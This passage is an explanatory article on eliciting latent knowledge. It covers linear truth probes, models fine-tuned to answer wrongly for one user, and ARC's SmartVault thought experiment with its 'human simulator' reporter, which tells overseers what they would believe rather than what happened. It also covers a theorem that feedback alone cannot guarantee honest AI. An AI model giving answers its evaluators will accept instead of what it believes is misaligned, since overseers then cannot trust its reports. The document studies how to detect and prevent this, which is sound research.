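# Eliciting latent knowledge from language models: methods, and what small evaluations can show

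## What latent knowledge is and how it is measured

Latent knowledge is information that a language model has and can use but may not state in its answers. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Asking a model what it knows is often good enough for everyday purposes, but it works poorly when training has pushed the answers away from the truth. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the research group's account of its own project, describes two ways this happens. People often write false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always true. Further training on human ratings can also make a model less truthful unless developers take steps against it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the resulting problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, in a 2021 report for the Alignment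 Research Center. The worry is that a model may come to know things its overseers do not, and that nobody could then tell from its answers whether it was reporting them.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a case in which a model's answer differs from what it knows. They took eight existing models and trained each one further to treat two named users differently. In one of their twelve datasets, the prompt contains a sum followed by a name. When the name is Alice, the model learns to answer correctly, so it calls 13 + 71 = 84 true. When the name is Bob, it learns to accept a sum only if the first digit is one too high, so it calls 13 + 71 = 94 true and 13 + 71 = 84 false. Nothing else in the prompt changes. A model that can add for Alice has presumably not lost the ability when Bob's name appears, and it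 may well need the right sum to produce Bob's wrong one. Mallen and colleagues wanted to know whether the correct answer is still present inside the model while it gives Bob the incorrect one, and whether someone could read it from the internals alone.

### Tokens, layers, activations and weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of processing steps called layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Given "New Orleans is in", a good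 model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write a whole answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Mistral 7B, one of the models that Mallen and colleagues trained, has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023). A prompt of ten tokens therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, before the model generates any text.

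Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The activation at any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Information written by an early layer can stay in the vector long after the last step that uses it, which matters for interpreting what a probe finds.

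The weights are the numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input. Mistral 7B has about seven billion of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations change with the text. Training sets the weights, usually in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller body of chosen material, which for chat assistants often includes human ratings of the model's answers. The Alice and Bob models were fine-tuned on questions with names attached. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to add to them.

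Researchers can look for latent knowledge in a model's weights, which store what it learned in training, or in its activations, which hold what it is computing about the text it is processing. Most elicitation methods read activations.

### Linear probes

The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads some property from activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take readings without changing it. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers it studied, a probe at the input misclassified 99% of images and a probe near the end misclassified 31%, with the error falling almost steadily in between. The layers cannot add information about the image, but they can change its form so that a linear probe can read it. A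 linear probe is so simple that it succeeds only where the network has already done most of the processing, which also makes it appealing for ELK. For example, the text "13 + 71 = 84" contains enough information to determine whether the sum is right, but checking it requires addition. If a linear probe can pick out the right sums from an activation, the model has probably done the addition.

The formula for a linear probe with two possible verdicts is

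p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation and w is a list with one number for each number in x. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the statement is true.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and take w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A statement with activation (1.5, 0.5) gets the total 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is 0.88. A statement with activation (−0.5, 1) gets −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, and p is 0.08. If w is drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper and each statement as a dot, dots further in the direction of the arrow have higher totals. If true and false statements separate along the arrow, researchers call it a truth direction. The same geometry applies to real activations,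 which have thousands of dimensions.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives a typical recipe for finding w. The researchers run the model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record the activation of the final token at one layer. They use the final token because attention carries information only forwards, so no earlier token can reflect the whole sentence. They put 70% of the statements in a training set and 30% in a test set. An optimiser then adjusts w over 1,000 small steps, leaving the language model unchanged, to reduce the probe's total penalty on the training set. The penalty is −log p for each true statement and −log(1 − p) for each false one. A true statement adds 0.11 to the total if p = 0.9 but 2.3 if p = 0.1, so confident mistakes increase it the most. This recipe does without b because it first subtracts the average activation from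 every activation. After fitting, the researchers freeze w and score the test statements.

A probe needs a separate test set because it has enough adjustable numbers to fit even random labels. On Mistral 7B it has 4,097 of them, 4,096 in w plus b. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate 4,097 points into any two groups, even if the groups were assigned by coin toss, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. Mallen and colleagues fitted their probes on up to 4,000 examples, so a perfect score on those examples would have shown almost nothing. They tested the probes on up to 1,000 others.

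Strictly, held-out data are examples used neither to fit a method nor to choose its settings. A researcher who tries all 32 layers and reports the best test score has used the test set to choose the layer, and the score will tend to be too high. Test scores can also mislead when the test set contains near-duplicates of training examples. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer*, used 30 logical arguments, each written out in 20 subject areas. A random split would have put versions of the same argument in both the training and test sets, so they trained on 29 arguments and tested on the thirtieth. They repeated this for every argument and chose the layer each time using only the training arguments.

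### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items that a method judges correctly. It requires a threshold: with a probe, the usual rule is to call a statement true if p is above 0.5. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires none. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one. To compute it, one compares every true item with every false item and counts the pairs in the right order:

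AUROC = (pairs in which the true item scores higher) / (number of true items × number of false items)

The measure is also common outside AI. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, for instance, uses it to test how well a model ranks patients who return to hospital above those who do not.

If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 50%, because the true statement at 0.4 falls below the threshold and the false one at 0.6 lies above it. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises accuracy to 75% but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the ranking is the same.

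An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing yields. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Changing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, a correction also used in gene-expression work such as *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*.

In the Alice and Bob models, a probe trained on Alice's prompts could have learned to read either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. These are the same on Alice's prompts, so testing on those prompts can't distinguish the two explanations. Mallen and colleagues therefore also tested on Bob's prompts, and for one comparison they kept only the examples where Bob's answer differs from the correct one. On those examples, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe consistently follows the truth, while a completely backward ranking, with an AUROC of 0, means that it consistently follows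 Bob's errors.

Villuri and colleagues showed that accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions to check. Half followed from their premises, and half did not because of a single edit. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 on arguments not used to train the probe. In a sense, the model's answers concealed knowledge, but the margin by which its output favoured yes over no also separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. This margin was always positive but tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold on it raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations.

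*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict definition of hidden knowledge. The paper pairs each question's correct answers with plausible incorrect ones and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is close to AUROC, but it compares answers only within a question and then averages over questions. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internals beats every score computable from its output probabilities by more than chance variation. Nobody can test every possible output score, so the paper compares a linear probe with established output scores. On about 1,700 factual questions and three open models, the probe scored 40% higher on average in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong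 one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

By this stricter standard, most of the small logic model's seemingly latent knowledge was already in its output. The probe raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.96. This gain is real but much smaller than it appears when the probe is compared with the model's answers, which were all "yes".

### Decodable, used, believed

A good score on held-out statements supports the claim that a fact is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the activations. However, the classifier may instead have learned a property that correlates with truth in the data, such as being widely repeated online.

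Finding a fact in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing in that step tests whether the model's own predictions depend on what the probe picks up. Barez and colleagues point out that some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing, since layers add to a vector without erasing it. In another of the Alice and Bob datasets, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". A model could give that answer without working out the logic, so even if a probe finds the correct verdict in the activations, the verdict may have no influence on the answer the model gives Bob. To show that the model uses the verdict, researchers have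 to intervene, for example by removing the relevant part of the activation and checking whether the answer changes.

Saying that a model believes something is a stronger claim still. *Are language models rational* (2024) points out that not every representation is a belief, even in a mind that has beliefs. Beliefs are held to a standard of truth, so a false belief is defective. When one of the Bob models answers Bob, for example, it must in some way represent the answer it will give him. That representation is decodable and the model certainly uses it, but it would be strange to say that the model believes the answer.

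Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling a representation belief-like. It should be accurate on matters where the model is expected to be right. It should be coherent, so that the verdict reverses when a statement is negated and stays the same when it is rephrased. It should be uniform, so that a single decoding method works across subjects such as cities and arithmetic. The model should also use the representation in producing its output. All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets them well enough for talk of belief to be useful.

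How much of this a researcher has to establish depends on the purpose. Decodability is enough for detecting false answers, provided that it holds up on new kinds of prompts. Showing that a model lied requires more, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believed it was false.

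## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge as Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it

Mallen and colleagues could score their probes because they knew the right answers to the sums. In a report published in December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked what to do when nobody knows the right answers because the model understands a situation better than anyone who could label it. The report contains no experiments. Using one imaginary example, a vault with a diamond in it, they work through a series of training methods that might make a model report what it knows, and look for a case in which each method would fail.

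### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond from robbers. It has many sensors, including a camera, and many actuators, which are devices that move things. People can watch the room through the camera, but they can't work out how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system controls the actuators.

The main part of the system is the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show if the SmartVault takes those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video gets a good rating.

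Nothing in this procedure checks the diamond itself. One plan might trap the robber, while another might let the robber leave with the diamond as the camera keeps showing a picture of it. Both produce a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so both get the same rating. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu do not want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor at once, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

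The predictor, however, has to predict the video accurately. If a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, a predictor that missed the screen would forecast a video of an empty pedestal. To forecast that the video will show a diamond, it has to take the screen into account, so information about the tampering must exist somewhere in its computation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to extract that information by asking a plain question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough reason to reject the plan, even if nobody could understand how the theft worked.

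The reporter, which answers such questions, is an extra output section attached to the predictor, with access to everything the predictor has computed. The obvious way to train it is on scenes where people are sure what happened. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy enough for people to spot. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened. This is easy-to-hard generalization, which researchers have since tried on language models. Christiano, Cotra and Xu found it plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already computed what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words.

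### Two reporters with the same training loss

To show how this training could go wrong, Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. For example, a node for "the alarm sounds" might have arrows coming from "a robber enters" and "the wiring is faulty". Once someone hears the alarm, the net gives new probabilities for the robber and the fault.

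In the predictor's Bayes net, one node stands for the action sequence and two more for the first and second parts of the video. The other nodes can stand for anything from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, works out the probabilities of all the other nodes, and outputs those for the second part of the video. The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net with different nodes. They look at the actions and the whole video, infer what probably happened, and answer each question from the nodes it concerns.

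Christiano, Cotra and Xu want the reporter to be a direct translator. This converts the values of the predictor's nodes into values for the human nodes that reflect what people should believe, and answers from those. They fear the reporter will instead be a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, then runs the human net to fill in the human nodes with what a person would believe from that information.

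| Scene | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | "It is there" | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A robber takes it in full view | "It is gone" | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames | "It is there" | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The training set contains only scenes like the first two, because people can label only those with confidence. The two reporters give identical answers on these scenes, so they have identical loss, the total penalty that training tries to reduce. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, could arrive at either. The reporters differ only on scenes like the third, where people need the reporter most and cannot check its answers.

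Labelling errors make the problem worse, because they push training towards the human simulator. Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes, and in three of them the labellers were fooled by a trick that usually fools people. Suppose also that each reporter gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and that training uses the same logarithmic penalty as for a probe. The human simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels, and its total penalty is about 10. The direct translator disagrees with three labels, each of which adds 4.6, so its total is about 24. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), observes that a single such mistake is enough, because "tell the truth" then no longer fits every example and "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

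### Ontology identification

A model's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate the problem with the diamond's location. A person might have one node for it, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy to describe in this case. A translator would search the points until it found the diamond, then set the human node to the option that includes that point.

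The correspondence is easy to find in the example because the example specifies what each of the predictor's nodes means. Nobody has such a specification for a real network. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the right correspondence when the model reasons in unfamiliar terms. The neatest illustrations come from physics, such as a predictor that represents only atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry more about messy mismatches, in which part of a network's computation matches no human concept and has no short explanation.

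Christiano, Cotra and Xu limit the problem to questions with a clear answer. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. It should say yes, although its own model of the world may contain no lasting object called a chair. If somebody has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, "yes, nothing has happened to it" is plainly wrong. They set aside less clear questions, such as whether a strawberry that an AI assembled from atoms is really a strawberry. They also don't define knowledge, arguing that research can go on without a definition as long as every known method fails in cases where nobody would doubt that the model knew better.

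### Builder and breaker

The report's method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad reporter, specifying how the predictor works, how people answer questions, and what the reporter learns instead of direct translation. The builder may object that this world is inconsistent, or that training would produce the right reporter in it. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new training method.

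The breaker's world can be unlikely as long as it is possible, but the failure in it has to be unambiguous. The model must understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer and know that the answer is wrong. This standard is very demanding for the builder, and every counterexample below depends on it.

The first proposals are ways to improve the labels. A person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool others who watch the video, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person might think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets this training example wrong. However, a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks all hundred, and it would match every label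 the operator can supply. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people such facts. Several schemes try to make that safe, including debate, in which AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu assume for the sake of argument that these schemes work. But they also want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, since otherwise developers might not use it. Training by gradient descent may give a model some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that relies on explanations people can follow. For example, training a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could take much less computation than training a system that explains why a protein folds as it does. The counterexample is therefore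 a reporter that simulates the best-informed people the computation budget allows, and it could miss any tampering that depends on knowledge those people lack.

A more speculative method, imitative generalization, would search for the change to the human Bayes net that most improves people's predictions. People would adopt the new net and use it to label scenes. But the net that predicts best may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". The ontology problem would then return, because people could forecast the video very well but couldn't tell from the net whether anyone had stolen anything.

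### Penalties on the reporter

If both reporters give the same answers in training, a method can only favour one of them based on how they arrive at those answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider adding a penalty to the loss, so that training favours the reporter with the lower penalty when the answers are equally good.

The first candidate is a penalty on complexity, which favours the direct translator only while it is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only needs a dictionary from one set of nodes to the other. But the size of the simulator depends only on the human net, while the dictionary can grow with the predictor's net. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the rule for translating can be short. If it represents molecules, atoms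 or fields, the rule may get longer with each step and eventually exceed the length of a description of human reasoning, at which point the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu concede that the physics example is not very realistic, but existing networks already look complicated enough inside that translating them could be hard.

A penalty on computation time works somewhat better. The direct translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to run human inference from the start. But the direct translator is still slow if the predictor has 10 trillion nodes and most answers depend on a large share of them. The simulator is faster whenever human inference about the training scenes is easy enough. Adding hard puzzles to the training set does not necessarily help, because some, such as an encrypted message, might be too hard for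 both reporters and so give neither an advantage. Christiano, Cotra and Xu could not rule out a cleverly chosen dataset on which simulation would always be slower.

Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The video is downstream of everything that causes it. The direct translator needs only what the predictor computes up to the diamond's location, while the simulator seems to need the finished video, so a penalty on using downstream variables should favour the translator. The counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A dishonest reporter can answer "safe" at that point, while an honest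 one has to use later variables and so incurs a higher penalty.

One could also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. Alexander compares this to testing a Chinese interpreter with a recording in Klingon, where anyone who translates it fluently is making things up. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor that represents video in the same way. But it could pass the test by first checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds a different one. This check takes little computation if the predictor has a short description, just as a few physical laws can describe an enormous number of atoms.

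The last main proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes have nearly the same actions and video, but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene looks suspicious. The simulator treats every scene separately, so this comparison might expose it. However, training against such checks may produce a reporter that computes which set of false stories would look consistent to people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspect that such a set always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine what is true. Finding it might also take little computation, since the task depends mostly on what people can check and little on the size of the predictor. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and it is the weakest of their counterexamples.

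### The prize contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered the public between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample ARC had described so far. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as ARC had to think of a new way to break it. ARC also told entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

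The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published that March, reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The number and quality of the proposals surprised ARC's staff, but most explored ideas the staff had already considered. ARC grouped about 90% of the proposals into families and gave a counterexample for each family.

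The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations. Honest answers contain a lot of information about those activations, and a simulation of human opinion should contain less. But the reporter could encode the missing information by varying its wording, or by inventing answers to questions on which people have no view, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

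Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter that changes its answer sharply when the world has changed only a little. For example, in a series of thefts, a robber might cover the camera with a false picture, taking one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt the picture goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. The direct translator reports a theft all ten times, while the simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. Applying the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one is the distance between the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would hardly change the representation but would reverse its meaning, so honest answers would also change sharply.

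A third family would train a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. With a weak predictor, honest translation may be the simplest solution, and each later reporter should then need only a small update. ARC connects this to a common optimistic view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, fundamentally different way of forecasting. The reporter must then learn a new translation all at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier.

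### From honest answers to normal reasons

By November 2022 ARC had moved almost entirely to an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers take many scenes in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, and find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why the predictor keeps forecasting a diamond. The explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a diamond, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it, rather than training a reporter to answer questions. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same for a different reason, and the check should flag the plan. If the training scenes contained no attempted robberies, the check might also flag a brilliant new defence,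 because the diamond would be safe for an unusual reason. The approach also requires a precise account of what counts as an explanation, which ARC did not have. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested detectors on models of the Alice and Bob kind and found none that worked across all models and tasks. In a more recent personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now works mainly on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without relying on samples of its output.

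### A theorem about feedback

ARC argued from examples, and Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the central worry into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added decision nodes and utility nodes. A decision node represents what the AI chooses, here its answer to a question, and a utility node represents the reward it gets in training. Arrows into the decision node show what the AI can observe, and arrows into the utility node show what the reward depends on.

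One of their examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. The AI may be able to infer it, but the developers cannot reward the AI for being right about sunshine, because they can only compare its answer with their own guess.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model of the world:

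Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′

Here Y is the variable in question, y is the answer, and Pr_A is the probability that the AI's model assigns. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest but wrong call. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and correctness coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations are enough to settle the question. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

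Their first result on training concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes, which the AI can predict. If a labeller occasionally makes a random error, the AI's best guess about the label is still the truth. But if labellers always accept fake diamonds, the AI will expect the label "safe" even when it believes the diamond was stolen, and because it is rewarded for matching the label, its best policy is to say "safe". Every AI that performs optimally in such training is therefore dishonest. This confirms the argument about labelling errors in the SmartVault, but only for predictable errors.

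The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Consider two possible goals:

- Goal 1: give the answer that is most probably true.
- Goal 2: give the answer that the evaluator will accept.

The evaluator is right in every training situation, so the same answers are optimal for both goals, and an AI that pursues goal 2 earns full reward throughout training. But in some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and the AI gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one. If the training method selects only for optimal performance in training, it may produce this AI. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

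The result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonest AIs are likely or quantify the risk. Much also depends on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Gradient descent may strongly favour honest solutions, but the theorem implies that developers would need some reason to think so beyond good behaviour in training.

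The theorem does not apply to feedback that draws on a model's internals if that feedback can tell the two kinds of AI apart, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide it. This agrees with ARC's advice to its contestants, although ARC's own counterexamples show that using internals is not enough, since a penalty on them can also favour the wrong reporter. The theorem also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it shows that the risk remains even without the problem of ontology identification.

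### Whether practice needs a worst-case solution

One natural objection is that this standard is too strict. A bridge engineer doesn't need a design that would survive every physically possible earthquake. The Alignment Research Center's breaker wins by describing a single possible world, however improbable, and several of the counterexamples require a predictor that is arbitrarily large and yet has a very short description. The Center itself says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Training on easy questions may simply work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu report that optimists about AI alignment tend to believe either that it will, or that weaker systems, whose work people can check in small pieces, will help solve the problem before it becomes serious.

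Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave two reasons for the strict standard. A method that works on today's models may stop working soon after models surpass people in important areas, perhaps with little warning and little time to find another. Testing an idea against imaginary cases is also quicker than building and training a system for each one. They were not certain that a worst-case solution exists, and Christiano put the chance at about 50%.

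The second ground justifies doing theory, but it does not make the counterexamples more likely to occur. The first is stronger, though it depends on how models change as they improve, which thought experiments cannot settle. In 2022 Christiano wrote that existing models did not pose hard instances of the problem. He expected ordinary training to be enough in the small test worlds he proposed, because little in them would make simulating a person the easier solution. Models have become far more capable since then, so his judgment may not hold for current ones.

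A linear probe used as a reporter for a language model might report what a person would say instead of translating honestly. With only a few thousand parameters, the probe is too small to simulate human reasoning, but it may not need to. The model learns from human writing and may well already compute what a person would say, and the probe could read that result directly. This weakens the argument that limiting a reporter's complexity favours honest translation. Some probes do follow the opinion of whichever character the model is playing.

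## Probes trained on labelled true and false statements

If people can label some statements as true or false, they can fit a probe to those labels and apply it to other statements. This is the most direct way to look for latent knowledge, but as with the reporter in the SmartVault, a probe that is accurate on the labelled examples may not be accurate on others.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one possible reason why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can predict the next statement better by distinguishing the two kinds of text. They trained a one-layer model on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts, and much later true and false statements separated along a direction in its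 activations.

### Choosing the statements, the token and the layer

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets that many later studies reuse. Most follow a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y", where x and y are numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They kept the statements simple because a probe can't find knowledge that the model lacks. Other datasets insert "not" or join two statements with "and" or "or".

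Small details of such datasets can reveal which statements are true. If the false city statements used random countries, most statements ending in "China" might be true, and a probe could do well using only the last word. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. They made each half of the "and" statements true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that both halves are true half the time.

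A probe might also detect how probable a sentence is, rather than whether it is true. For the plain city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigns to the text. For the negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns the highest probability to France after "The city of Paris is not in". Testing on both sets therefore helps to show whether a probe detects truth or probability.

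Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to read the activations. They gave the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for its label. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and stored the activations. They reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation of one token at one layer with the stored one from the same position. If the model moved towards TRUE, that activation carried information that affected the answer. The important positions were the city's name, the last word of the statement, the full stop after it, and the tokens just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark chose the activation at the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

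In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) instead chose the layer where true and false statements were, on average, furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this was layer 12.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Logistic regression, the method behind the probe formula given earlier, adjusts the weights step by step until the labels fit. The difference of means needs no such search:

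θ = (mean activation of the true statements) − (mean activation of the false statements)

After subtracting the overall average from an activation x, the score is θ·x, and a positive score counts as "true".

Suppose activations have two numbers, and truth changes only the first, so the true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0). Suppose another property, such as how famous the city is, raises or lowers both numbers together. Eight statements might then look like this:

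| Label | Activation | Score with θ = (4, 0) | Score with corrected direction (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (5, 3) | 20 | 13 |
| True | (3, −1) | 12 | 19 |
| True | (1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| True | (−1, −3) | −4 | 7 |
| False | (1, 3) | 4 | −7 |
| False | (−1, −1) | −4 | −1 |
| False | (−3, 1) | −12 | −19 |
| False | (−5, −3) | −20 | −13 |

The difference of means gets six of the eight statements right, but it gets a true one about an obscure city and a false one about a famous city wrong. The correction multiplies θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the two numbers vary within each group. Here both numbers have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so Σ⁻¹θ points along (5, −4). This direction uses the second number to subtract the effect of fame, and it gets all eight right. Logistic regression, run long enough without a penalty on large weights, settles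 on the direction (2, −1), which also gets all eight right.

The tilted directions classify these statements better, but a change in truth alone moves the activations along (1, 0). Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test and training statements come from the same dataset, since other properties may vary differently in other datasets. They also prove that, with unlimited data, the corrected direction matches the one from logistic regression if the activations for true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same covariance.

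### Transfer between topics and changing the model's answers

Marks and Tegmark tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They trained each probe on one dataset, or on a pair of datasets with opposite statements, and tested it on the others. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Number comparisons and translations have little in common on the surface, so this is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than a feature of one topic.

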